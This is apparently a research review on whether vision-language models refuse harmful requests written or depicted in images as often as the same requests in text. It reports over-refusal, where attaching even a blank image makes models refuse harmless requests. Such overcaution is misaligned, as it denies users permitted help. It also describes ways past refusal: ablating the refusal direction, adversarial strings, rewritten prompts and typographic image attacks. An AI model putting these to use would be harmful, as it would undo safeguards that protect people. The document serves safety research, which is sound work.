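# Do language models' refusal mechanisms respond to harmful requests delivered as images?

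## What is a refusal mechanism, and how does an image reach it?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Developers usually build one by attaching an image-reading network to an existing language model, which has often already learned from written examples to refuse harmful requests, such as a demand for bomb-making instructions. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a VLM may comply with a harmful request in a picture even when the language model inside it would refuse the same content in text. This failure alone does not show whether the computation that produces refusals received a faint signal, received no signal, or is the wrong kind of computation for pictures.

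### From the image to the first answer token

LLaVA is the easiest VLM to follow from end to end. Liu, Li and colleagues built it from two existing networks in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). When a user sends a photograph and a question, LLaVA crops the photograph to a square and divides it into 576 patches, and a vision encoder called CLIP turns each patch into a vector (*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, 2024). These vectors do not fit the language model's input, so a small network, the projector, converts them. In the original LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix W, and the conversion was H = WZ, where Z holds the encoder's vectors and H the converted ones. The converted vectors, called visual tokens, have the same length as the vectors that stand for words, and LLaVA puts them in one sequence with the words of the question.

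The language model inside the VLM, its backbone, then processes that sequence much as it would process text. Qwen2.5-VL, a later model family, works the same way, and *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes its image vectors as entering the context like any other token's embedding.

The backbone keeps a vector, called the hidden state, for each position in the sequence, and each layer updates it in two steps. Attention adds information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. Because attention cannot draw on later positions, the visual tokens receive no information from the question when the image comes first. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) notes that anything researchers decode from these tokens therefore depends only on the image. In one of the paper's examples, the tokens covering a plate decode to nothing recognisable in the early layers, but to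 "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward.

The chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, adds a few fixed tokens after the user's words. At the last of these tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible first token of its answer. Stock refusals begin in a few ways, so these probabilities already show much of the decision to refuse or answer. Li and colleagues score a model's tendency to refuse by adding up the probabilities of the first tokens of 17 stock refusal phrases.

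An image can therefore cause a refusal only if attention carries information from the visual tokens to these last positions in a form that the refusal computation responds to. The route depends on what the image contains. If it contains a written request, the visual tokens could in principle hold the entire request. If it shows a scene and the accompanying text only asks for the steps of "this activity", neither part is a harmful request by itself. In that case, if the image comes before the text, the harmful meaning can form only in the later tokens as they draw on the image.

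In some newer models, image features enter the language model at several layers. Qwen3-VL, according to its developer Qwen (2025), uses a two-layer network to compress each 2 × 2 block of encoder features into one visual token. It also feeds features from three depths of the vision encoder directly into the hidden states of the backbone's first three layers. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines nine checkpoints with this design and finds three separate implementations. Findings about LLaVA's layers need rechecking before being applied to these models.

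The order of training also matters. Liu and colleagues started from Vicuna, a finished chat model. They first trained only W, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, while keeping Vicuna and the vision encoder frozen. Then they trained W and Vicuna together on 158,000 examples, each with an image, an instruction and an answer, a stage they called visual instruction tuning. Models made by adding a vision encoder to a finished language model are called adapted models. Natively multimodal models are trained on text and images together from early on.

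Li and colleagues classify Qwen3-VL as adapted, but it fits that category less clearly than LLaVA does. Qwen first trained only the connecting network, on about 67 billion tokens, then trained the whole model on roughly two trillion more. The fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that shape how the model answers users came after that. The finished model's refusal mechanism may therefore have taken its final form after the backbone could already read images.

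There are decent reasons to expect refusal learned from text to carry over to images. The same weights process both text and visual tokens, and the projector's training pushes visual tokens towards vectors that the backbone can already use. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested how language-like those vectors are by comparing the hidden states of visual tokens with hidden states from about three million written captions. GPT-5 then judged whether the nearest matches described the image patch. Across 15 VLMs, 68% of visual tokens had a fitting match, compared with 32% and 24% for two older methods that use isolated vocabulary items instead of words in sentences. In nine of the 15 models, the researchers had trained only the projector, so those backbones had not adapted to images.

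A refusal mechanism that responds to meaning might react to a picture of a knife as it reacts to text if the picture reaches the backbone as something close to the word "knife" in a sentence. Nearest-match results don't establish that it does, because a visual token can have a sensible nearest neighbour among text tokens and still be far from all of them. Krojer and colleagues also found that visual tokens at the input and in the early layers most resemble text from the middle layers, around layers 8 to 16, which suggests that they enter partway through the processing that words undergo. Even a close match to "knife" would represent only an object, while a harmful request also needs an act and somebody who wants instructions for it.

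### The refusal direction

A refusal mechanism is the internal computation that detects a harmful request and causes the model to decline it. The best-known handle on it comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, all on text. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the hidden states at the template tokens after the instruction, and subtracted one average from the other. At a chosen layer and token position:

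r = (mean hidden state on harmful prompts) − (mean hidden state on harmless prompts)

Every combination of layer and position yields a candidate for r. The researchers kept the candidate that, on separate validation prompts, best switched refusal off and on while changing the model's other behaviour least. Let u be r scaled to length one, so u = r / ‖r‖, and let h be any hidden state. The measurements and interventions are then short formulas:

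- **Projection:** p = u · h. This number gives how far the hidden state extends along the refusal direction.
- **Ablation:** h′ = h − (u · h) u. This removes the component along u and leaves the rest alone. Arditi and colleagues applied it at every layer and every position.
- **Addition:** h′ = h + r. This pushes a hidden state from the harmless average towards the harmful one. They applied it at one layer, across all positions.

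Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Ablating u sharply reduced refusals and led the models to give unsafe answers. Adding u increased refusals on 100 harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

Based on these two tests, Arditi and colleagues call the direction "necessary and sufficient" for refusal. It is necessary in the narrow sense that these models, on these written prompts, lost the ability to refuse once the component along u was removed, and sufficient in that a push along r produced refusals even when nothing in the prompt called for one. Neither result establishes that u represents harm. The researchers acknowledge that it might represent danger or something without a simple name, and they present the work more as an existence proof than as a careful account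 of how to find the direction.

Addition leaves a further gap for images because it tests only the second step of the mechanism, from the direction to the refusal. It skips the first step, in which the input moves the hidden state along u. That step can fail on its own, even in text. Arditi and colleagues gave Qwen 1.8B Chat harmful instructions followed by a string of characters optimised to defeat refusal. The hidden states at the last token then aligned with u about as weakly as they do for harmless instructions, and the attention heads that normally contribute most to u had shifted their attention from the instruction to the string. This result covers one string in one small model, but an image could plausibly also leave the second step intact and fail to trigger it.

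Later work suggests that the single refusal direction is part of a larger structure. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions all control refusal. They also found separate refusal directions, where ablating one barely affects the others. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6, yet steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. They attribute this shared effect to a core of sparse autoencoder features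 that the directions have in common.

The approach fails on one model, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that reasons before it answers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the refusal direction from the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of refusals with coherent output. A direction averaged over the reasoning text removed 88% of refusals, but it made the output incoherent.

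These results limit what a measurement on images can establish. An image that produces no projection on r may still engage a refusal mechanism that r doesn't capture. And if adding r makes a VLM refuse harmful images, that alone proves little, because adding r also makes a model refuse harmless requests, such as a request to discuss yoga.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction cluster mainly by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last template token cluster by whether the model refuses. When they left out the template tokens, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 96.0% to 58.9%. They also appended a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Steering the model along the harmfulness direction moved its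 answer towards yes, whereas the model still answered "No" when steered along the refusal direction.

A model could therefore fail to refuse a harmful request in an image because it doesn't recognise the harm, or because recognising it doesn't lead to refusal. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) reviews this literature and lists further cases in which models represent something without acting on it, and others in which a direction predicts a behaviour well but does not influence it. A projection onto a direction is therefore weaker evidence of the direction's influence on behaviour than an ablation.

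### Four inputs that studies mix

Studies of VLM safety put the harm in different places, and a refusal means something different in each case.

| Input | Written instruction | Image | Harmful request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typographic request | Neutral | A harmful request, written out as text | Yes |
| Depicted request | Neutral | A scene that supplies the harmful content | Yes |
| Harmful written request beside an image | Harmful by itself | Anything, including a blank | Yes |
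| Harmful image with a harmless question | Harmless | Harmful | No |

*DUAL-Bench* (2025) builds its typographic inputs by pairing a fixed prompt, "Describe the image.", with a picture of a written instruction, in a harmful version (how to make a bomb) and a harmless one (how to make a cake). Having matched versions is useful, but the fixed prompt is less so, because a model can follow it without causing harm by replying that the image contains a question about bombs. Li and colleagues instead use a neutral instruction to list in detail the steps for the activity in the image, which works for both typographic and depicted requests.

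They paired each of three prompts (this instruction, a harmful written request and an unrelated harmless question) with each of eight image conditions, including no image, a blank, random noise, a harmful scene and three styles of rendered text. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 98.1% of harmful written requests beside a harmful picture, 95.1% of typographic requests and 89.2% of depicted requests, but only 25.4% of harmless questions beside a harmful picture. Pooling these inputs in one benchmark is a bad idea because the overall refusal rate could fall almost anywhere in that range, depending on the mixture.

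The 98.1% is weak evidence about images, since the written request alone is enough to trigger a refusal. The 25.4% refusal rate for harmless questions beside harmful pictures is also easy to misread. The right response to such a question is usually to answer it, so a mechanism that took full account of the image could produce the same low figure. Li and colleagues, however, take the figure as a sign that the safety mechanism responds to the text and not the image. The typographic and depicted requests are the ones that bear on the question, because only the image makes them harmful.

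### Refusal rate, attack success and over-refusal

The refusal rate is the share of inputs that a model declines. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful inputs that the model answers unsafely, as scored by a stated judge. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, and researchers report it as the refusal rate on harmless inputs.

ASR and the refusal rate don't always add up to 100%, because a model can fail to help without refusing. For example, it might misread the lettering in an image and comment on the font. This is a minor issue with written requests, but with images it can distort a comparison, because a VLM that reads badly may look safe by ASR and unsafe by refusal rate.

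Results also depend on how responses are scored. Keyword scoring searches a response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". It takes little compute and is repeatable, but it misses refusals with unusual wording and counts a response that apologises and then complies as a refusal. For this reason, Arditi and colleagues also report a safety score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content. Li and colleagues use GPT-4o to label each response as refusal or compliance. A judge of refusal and a judge of harm can classify the same response differently, so an ASR is hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used.

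A VLM may also decline because the image does not contain the answer, which *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) distinguishes from a safety refusal. A keyword list that contains "I cannot" would count "I cannot make out the text" as a safety refusal, and a judge with only two labels might make the same mistake.

Attaching any image, even a blank one, can increase over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) pairs harmless written prompts with a blank canvas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 2% of neutral prompts with or without the canvas. Adding the canvas raised its refusal rate from 12% to 63% on benign prompts that look toxic, and from 3% to 36% on benign prompts about sensitive topics. Some of the refusals that studies count on image inputs may therefore be reactions to the presence of an image rather than its content, and a study needs a blank-image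 condition to subtract them.

### Three hypotheses

If a VLM refuses a request in text but answers the same request in an image, the image may be reaching the refusal mechanism only weakly. This hypothesis predicts that the average projection is higher for harmful images than for harmless ones, but by a smaller margin than for text, as *V-DEAL* (2026) suggests for harmful video. It also predicts that amplifying the existing signal restores refusal, and that ablating the text direction eliminates any refusals the model already gives to images.

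According to a second hypothesis, the mechanism is intact but images fail to trigger it. Hidden states from images may sit in a different region from those of text, a displacement that researchers call the modality shift, or the relevant information may arrive after the layers that would use it. In the simplest version, delivery as an image adds the same vector s to every hidden state, which changes each projection by u · s for harmful and harmless inputs alike. The gap D stays the same, but harmful images may now fall below the level at which the model refuses. Subtracting s would undo the change without training on any examples of refusals. Within one layer, this distinguishes the shift from a weak signal, because subtracting a constant cannot widen a gap that has shrunk. Later layers are nonlinear, so the arithmetic holds only approximately for the final answer.

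The third possibility is that refusing images needs a mechanism the model lacks. The backbone may recognise the objects in an image but form no representation that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In that case, no fixed correction would help, and adding r would make the model refuse pictures indiscriminately. The model would have to learn to refuse through new training on images, and those refusals should survive ablation of the text direction.

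A correction that raises refusal of harmful images supports the first or second hypothesis only if the model still answers harmless ones. If training raises refusal, it might have built a new mechanism or only re-routed images to the old one, and an ablation afterwards is needed to find out which. A single model may also fit more than one hypothesis. For example, it might read a written request in an image well enough to trigger the text mechanism weakly, but have no mechanism for combining a photograph with the words "this activity" into a request it should refuse.

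## Do models refuse requests in images as often as requests in text?

In 2023, Gong, Ran and colleagues reported in *FigStep* that vision-language models (VLMs) often answered harmful requests in images even though the language models they were built on had learned to refuse such requests as text. The same year, Xin Liu and colleagues released *MM-SafetyBench*, a set of harmful requests with matching images for comparing models. Newer VLMs have improved unevenly. Many refuse a request written inside an image about as often as the same request in plain text, but refuse noticeably less often when a picture has to supply the harmful content.

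### The same requests in text and in images

The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who gave ten VLMs the same 472 harmful requests, each in 24 combinations of prompt and image, for about 11,300 inputs per model. The table shows refusal rates for four of these combinations. The typographic and depicted requests came with the neutral instruction to list the steps.

| Model | Written request, no image | Typographic request | Depicted request | Harmless question, harmful picture |
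|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 72.3% | 56.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 95.1% | 89.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.6% | 88.7% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 93.9% | 50.8% | 17.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 57.8% | 5.5% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 87.1% | 55.4% | 8.4% |
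| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 17.4% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% | 10.4% | 3.5% |

On average, the ten models refused 92.6% of written requests, 87.5% of typographic requests and 65.3% of depicted ones. In seven models, the typographic rate was within five points of the text rate. With 472 requests for each model in each format, sampling error alone is one or two points, so some of those differences are indistinguishable from noise. The other three models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-2B and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, refused typographic requests 12 to 18 points less often than written ones.

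Every model refused depicted requests less often than typographic ones. Refusal rates for depicted requests were lower than those for text requests by about 5 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B and up to 69 in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which complied with nearly nine in ten depicted requests. Training on images from early on doesn't reliably prevent this drop, since Li and colleagues class both the model that refused depicted requests most often (Qwen3.5-9B) and the one that refused them least often (GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking) as natively multimodal.

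The version of Qwen3.5-9B that reasons before answering refused typographic requests only six percentage points less often than the standard version, but it refused 50.8% of depicted requests, compared with 93.4% for the standard version. Reasoning might lead the model to interpret the picture as innocent, or to justify answering a request it would otherwise refuse. The refusal rates don't show which explanation is right.

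Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on how much harmful text a model can read out of the image. That fits the ordering, but a scene may also lose part of the request, whereas lettering contains all of it. A picture of a man at a laptop, for example, could represent online fraud or filing a tax return. If the harmful part is missing from the picture, even a perfect refusal mechanism has nothing to respond to. Describing each picture in words and giving the description to the same model as text would help control for this. None of the eight image conditions does so, so the 22-point gap between typographic and depicted requests probably overestimates how badly refusal fails on scenes.

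The scoring adds uncertainty to the same column. The GPT-4o judge's prompt includes the query and the response but not the image. It classifies both generic non-answers and warnings that contain no usable harmful content as refusals, and reserves "comply" for substantive harmful content. If a model mistakes a picture of drug production for cooking and lists the steps of a recipe, its response fits neither label well.

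The published tables also don't show how often the same models refuse harmless requests in images, such as listing the steps for baking bread. For the neutral instruction, they cover only harmful scenes and harmful lettering. A high refusal rate in the typographic or depicted column could therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to give instructions from images.

### How the choice of requests affects the comparison

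Li and colleagues chose the 472 requests because models refuse them as text. They started with 1,873 requests from *MM-SafetyBench* and HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing language models. A quality check left 992. They then kept a request only if at least eight of the ten VLMs refused it in plain text, which removed another 520.

Selecting requests that models refuse in text makes sense for testing whether refusal carries over to images, since a request that models already answer in text can't show a loss of refusal. The selection also partly explains the high text refusal rates. If at least eight of ten models refuse each request in text, the average text rate cannot fall below 80%. The image conditions had no such floor, and some of the drop would appear even if images made no difference, because a few borderline requests passed the filter through lucky wording or a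 generous judgement.

Li and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to requests that models strongly tend to refuse. The rates do not estimate how often these VLMs refuse harmful requests in general. For more than half of the requests that passed the quality check, at least three of the ten models answered the text version.

### Adding an image to a harmful written request

When the written prompt was already harmful, the image usually made little difference. Five of the ten models refused more than 90% of these prompts in every image condition. Li and colleagues highlight two exceptions, in opposite directions.

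Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of the harmful prompts without an image but only 76.9% when a harmful picture accompanied them. In about half the cases where it switched from refusing to complying, it mentioned the image before it complied. Li and colleagues suggest that the picture reframes the request and so gets around the refusal mechanism. With a harmless photograph, the refusal rate was 90.9%, so adding a picture cannot alone explain the whole drop. But a blank image and random noise lowered the rate by about six points, which suggests that part of the drop is unrelated to harmful content.

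Qwen3-VL-2B had its lowest refusal rate, 85.6%, when there was no image. Adding any image raised the rate, to 95.6% with a blank image and 99.3% with a harmless photograph. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that visual tokens put the model into a stricter mode. Recognition of harm in the image can't be the cause, since the harmless photograph had the largest effect.

Two other models also refused less often when an image accompanied the text request. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's refusal rate fell from 79.2% to 67.8% when the image was a harmful picture, and InternVL3.5-8B's fell from 92.3% to 81.8% when the image repeated the request in writing.

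### Harmful content that the user doesn't ask about

The last column of the table shows that models refused between 3.5% and 41.6% of harmless questions beside harmful pictures. Little of this was a response to harm, because most models refused about as often beside harmless photographs. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 37.1% of similar questions beside a harmless photograph, so the harmful picture added less than five points. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two rates were nearly identical, at 18.4% and 18.6%. Gemma-4-31B refused slightly more often beside the harmless photographs. Only Qwen3-VL-32B showed a large difference, 24.8% against 8.8%.

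Harmful text in an image had a stronger effect on most models. When the image accompanied a harmless, unrelated question, Qwen3-VL-32B refused 54.5% of the time and Qwen3-VL-2B refused 59.9% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models reading the words, which triggers the refusal mechanism they use for text. If so, the mechanism responds to harmful words in the context rather than to the user's request.

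Qwen3.5-9B refused every typographic request when the user asked it to list the steps. When the user asked a harmless question alongside the same lettering, it refused only 10.6% of the time, about as often as with an image of random noise. It apparently read the words in both cases and refused when the user asked it to act on them. Qwen3-VL-32B refused almost as many typographic requests (97.6%), but it also refused most of the harmless questions. Two models can therefore look equally safe on typographic requests while their refusals depend on different things.

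*DUAL-Bench* examines this behaviour on a larger scale by instructing 18 VLMs to describe images. Its main test contains 1,200 images of harmful written instructions in 12 categories, from violent crime to defamation, along with a harmless version of each. GPT-3.5 generated the harmful instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmless versions by replacing the harmful items while keeping the structure.

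Refusal rates on the harmful images ranged from 2.8% for GPT-5 and Pixtral-12B to 70.4% for GPT-4.1. On the harmless images, 14 of the 18 models refused less than 1% of the time, including GPT-4.1 at 0.6%. The harmful and harmless images differ in little besides the meaning of the words, so the gap between GPT-4.1's two rates is good evidence that harmful writing in an image can trigger refusal.

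*DUAL-Bench* counts refusing to describe the image as over-refusal, since the user asked only for a description. Its preferred response describes the image and warns about the harmful text without spreading its details. GPT-5-Nano gave this response most often, in just 12.9% of cases. By this standard, GPT-4.1's high refusal rate is a failure. GPT-5 had a low refusal rate, but it gave the preferred response only 2.2% of the time, so it didn't quite succeed either.

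Some refusals in *DUAL-Bench* occur because the model follows the wrong instruction. In one case, GPT-4.1 tried to carry out a harmless instruction written in the image instead of describing it, and the judge scored the result as a refusal. Llama 4 Scout refused 12.7% of the time on harmless images, and *DUAL-Bench* attributes most of its errors on these images to the same mistake.

The wording of the user's instruction also seems to affect refusal rates a great deal. *DUAL-Bench* asked for a description, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 20.9% of its harmful images. Li and colleagues asked for steps, and the same model refused 78.8% of their typographic requests. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the instruction may not account for the whole difference. Still, a refusal rate for "text in images" is hard to interpret without knowing the instruction that accompanied it.

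Changes in the image's appearance and the text's language also affect the rates. A noisy background raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 70% to 82%. Translating the text into Chinese lowered Qwen2.5-VL-32B's rate of direct answers from 80% to 61%, and GPT-5-Nano's from 86% to 62%. Models that refused most often also tended to be the least stable under such changes.

### The effect of attaching any image

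All these comparisons change both where the request appears and whether an image is present. *The Uncontrolled Variable* isolates the effect of an image's presence with its blank canvas. The canvas sharply raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on harmless but toxic-looking prompts, and on the same prompts it raised GPT-4o mini's from 12% to 46% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 11% to 34%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate barely changed.

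The researchers tested whether the increase in refusals was a sensible precaution and found that it depended on which uninformative image was attached. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 points more often with a black canvas than with a white one of the same size. Users may attach images more often in risky situations, which could justify more caution whenever an image is present, but that caution shouldn't depend on the color of a blank canvas. Telling the models to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase.

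Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate rose from 14% to 40% when researchers added a system message telling it to respond to the text and disregard any attached file, even though they had attached no image. A message with just the instruction to respond to the text raised the rate by 10 points.

A moderation filter around a hosted model could cause such effects, but Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same behaviour when the researchers ran it themselves with no filter. They also checked whether the model refuses more as its input gets longer. Without an image, it refused 54% of the harmless but toxic-looking prompts. Padding those prompts with irrelevant text never raised the rate above 54%, whereas image canvases that took up about as many tokens raised it to 73–86%.

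The canvas's effect differs across generations of the same model family. It raised the refusal rate by 8 points in the oldest of three Qwen models, by 1 point in the next and by 28 in the newest. The effect can also reverse. Attaching the canvas to harmful written requests raised Pixtral-12B's attack success rate from 48% to 81%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B became less safe by a similar amount. This suggests that the opposite reactions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-2B in the experiment by Li and colleagues are examples of a general variation between models.

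A fairer baseline for typographic requests is therefore the harmful written request beside a blank image, which Li and colleagues also tested. Adding the blank image hardly changes the average refusal rate across their ten models (92.5% instead of 92.6%), but it does change the rates of individual models. Against this baseline, Qwen3-VL-2B's shortfall on typographic requests grows from 13 points to 23, because the blank image made the model refuse more often. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's shortfall shrinks from 17.5 points to 10. An image can thus make a model more likely to refuse in general while the model responds less to the request inside it, and the two effects may partly cancel in the overall refusal rate.

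### What OpenAI's system cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the safety document published with the models, reports how often a model's output stays within OpenAI's policies when text and an image together make a disallowed request. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model, scored 97.5% on extremism, 98.6% on erotic content, 98.9% on self-harm and 99.9% on hate. The card gives no refusal rate for these inputs, so it doesn't settle whether the model refuses requests in images as often as requests in text.

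These scores don't show whether Sol refused, since responses other than refusals can also count as safe. The table also doesn't separate requests whose harm lies in the image from requests whose text is already harmful, and there is no matching text-only set. In the same card, Sol has lower scores on a separate set of difficult conversations, such as 94.5% on self-harm, but OpenAI built that set from cases its earlier models had handled badly, so the difference doesn't show that images make the model safer.

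In August, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and the smaller model Luna. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the accompanying update, has the same kind of table, for the models at their lowest reasoning settings. Sol scored 92.3% on self-harm and 95.0% on extremism, and Luna scored 90.9% and 93.0%. These scores are lower than the July ones, but the model versions also changed, so the scores don't show that less reasoning caused the drop.

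OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the image tests using a new measure, the rate of "safe completion", which again combines refusals with other safe responses. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, except for a decline on hate that was not statistically significant. The three documents suggest that unsafe answers to OpenAI's image tests are uncommon, but they don't show whether the models would refuse the same requests more often as text.

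### Why some attack success rates exceed 80%

An attack success rate (ASR) above 80% on image inputs is compatible with the high refusal rates that Li and colleagues found, because much of the difference comes from the choice of model. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Pixtral-12B had an ASR of 81%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 7% and InternVL3-8B had 2% on the same harmful prompts, with the same blank canvas and the same judge. Models also varied widely in the experiment by Li and colleagues, where GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking complied with 90% of depicted requests and Qwen3.5-9B complied with 7%.

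The choice of prompts can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues kept requests that models refuse in text, which tends to produce high refusal rates, while test sets built from prompts that have already got past some model's refusals tend to produce low ones. In the Astra card, OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do worse than Astra on a text test partly because attackers designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

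How a request is written also affects whether a model refuses it. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, without any image, Qwen3-VL-8B had an ASR of 2% on plain harmful requests, but between 17% and 63% on another set that the researchers had rewritten in four ways to get past its refusals. A benchmark that combines rewritten requests with images could therefore report a high ASR even if the images contributed little. Adding a blank canvas lowered the ASR for three of the four rewritings and raised it for the fourth, though the increase was not statistically significant.

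The choice of judge can widen the gap further. GPT-5 refused 2.8% of the harmful images in *DUAL-Bench*. Counting every other response as a successful attack would give an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.2%, even though the user had asked only for a description. The judge that Li and colleagues used counts generic non-answers as refusals, which lowers the ASR instead. *The Uncontrolled Variable* judges whether the response itself is harmful, using the HarmBench classifier's criteria. Its three judges gave effects in the same direction and of roughly the same size, but the checks against human labels covered only about 50 responses per condition.

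The attack success rate (ASR) on image inputs has to be compared with the rate for the same requests in text to show what effect the images have. Pixtral-12B answered 48% of harmful prompts unsafely with no image attached and 81% with a canvas that contained nothing harmful, so the canvas accounts for 33 percentage points.

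## Does visual instruction tuning weaken refusal?

Developers of adapted models usually retrain a language model that already refuses harmful requests. The retraining may weaken refusal in general, in which case the VLM should also refuse fewer harmful written requests than the original language model did. Or it may preserve refusal of written requests without extending it to images. Either could explain why VLMs answer harmful requests in images. Researchers have tested these explanations mainly on LLaVA-style models from 2023 and 2024, which are now outdated. In those models, refusal of written requests did weaken, but the drop doesn't seem large enough to account for the failures on images.

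### Written requests before and after tuning

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, followed LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a language model with extensive safety training, through the two training stages that produced LLaVA-1.5, and measured its safety every 400 steps. The attack success rate (ASR) on written requests rose from 10.4% for the original model to 54.4% for the finished VLM, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. On three image benchmarks, including *MM-SafetyBench* and *FigStep*, the finished VLM had an ASR of 96.2%. LLaMA-2 cannot read images, so there is no baseline for the image result.

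The average for text hides a large difference between two sets of prompts. The ASR rose from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench, a collection of harmful requests, and from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak, which draws on tactics for getting past refusals. The average is much closer to the WildJailbreak figure, so it mostly reflects how the model handles disguised requests.

The VLM also refused fewer harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous (such as how to kill a Python process), the refusal rate fell from 68.0% to 19.6%. The model may therefore have become more willing to answer everything, rather than worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Vicuna 7B, the ASR on text rose from 11.6% to 58.7% while refusals on XSTest barely changed (27.3% to 25.3%), so the drop in refusals seems more specific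 to harmful requests in that model.

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) got a different result when they compared Vicuna 7B with LLaVA-1.5-7B, the VLM built on it. Vicuna refused 26.0% of the harmless XSTest questions, while LLaVA refused 8.8%. It is therefore unsettled whether the loss of refusals is selective.

The weakening seems specific to refusal, though. LLaMA-2's average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and multilingual ability was 51.4% both before and after visual instruction tuning.

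Zong and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, because they gave each VLM and its original language model identical text with no image. They counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. On AdvBench's plain harmful instructions, the ASR rose only from 3.3% for Vicuna 7B to 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. On XSTest's 200 unsafe questions, it rose from 9.5% to 26.5%. The AdvBench ASR rose more between LLaMA-2 and MiniGPT-v2, the VLM built on it, from zero to 19.0%.

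In *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) compared three VLMs with their backbones and labelled 1,800 responses by hand. LLaVA-1.5 13B produced 6% more harmful content than its backbone, Vicuna, on plain questions and 27.5% more when a jailbreak prompt came first. But the VLMs always received an image, either relevant or blank, while the backbones received only text. *The Uncontrolled Variable* reports that VLM refusal depends partly on whether an image is attached, so some of this difference may not come from visual instruction tuning.

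### Harmful training data or the training itself

Some of the weakening comes from harmful examples in the training data. Zong and colleagues ran Llama Guard over LLaVA's data and found 247 unsafe samples, including sexual material and jailbreak prompts. After they removed these and retrained the model, the attack success rate on XSTest's unsafe questions fell from 26.5% to 22.5%, still more than twice Vicuna's 9.5%.

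The harmful samples did more damage under low-rank adaptation (LoRA), even though it trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5-7B had an ASR of 31.0% on the same questions, which fell to 21.5% after the cleaning. Zong and colleagues suggest that models trained with LoRA learn more readily from a few examples, including harmful ones.

Lee and colleagues had filtered their data before training, using Llama Guard 3 for the text and a classifier for explicit images. The rise to 54.4% occurred despite this filtering. Classifiers miss some harmful examples, so neither study proves that perfectly clean data would still weaken refusal. But given both results, harmful data is unlikely to explain most of the loss.

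Images may not be essential to the weakening of refusal either. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) reviews earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless written instructions also made language models less safe. Lee and colleagues' result could therefore be an ordinary effect of further training on data with few refusals. A control model trained for as many steps on harmless text alone would show how much the images add, but none of these comparisons includes one.

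### Which layers lose refusal

Lee and colleagues looked for where tuning had weakened refusal by giving harmful questions to LLaMA-2 and the VLM made from it, then comparing the two models' hidden states at the last position in each layer. The cosine similarity was close to 1.0 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and about 0.2 in the deepest layers. They were most interested in layers 6 to 14 because earlier work on text-only models had found that these layers matter most for recognising and refusing malicious requests.

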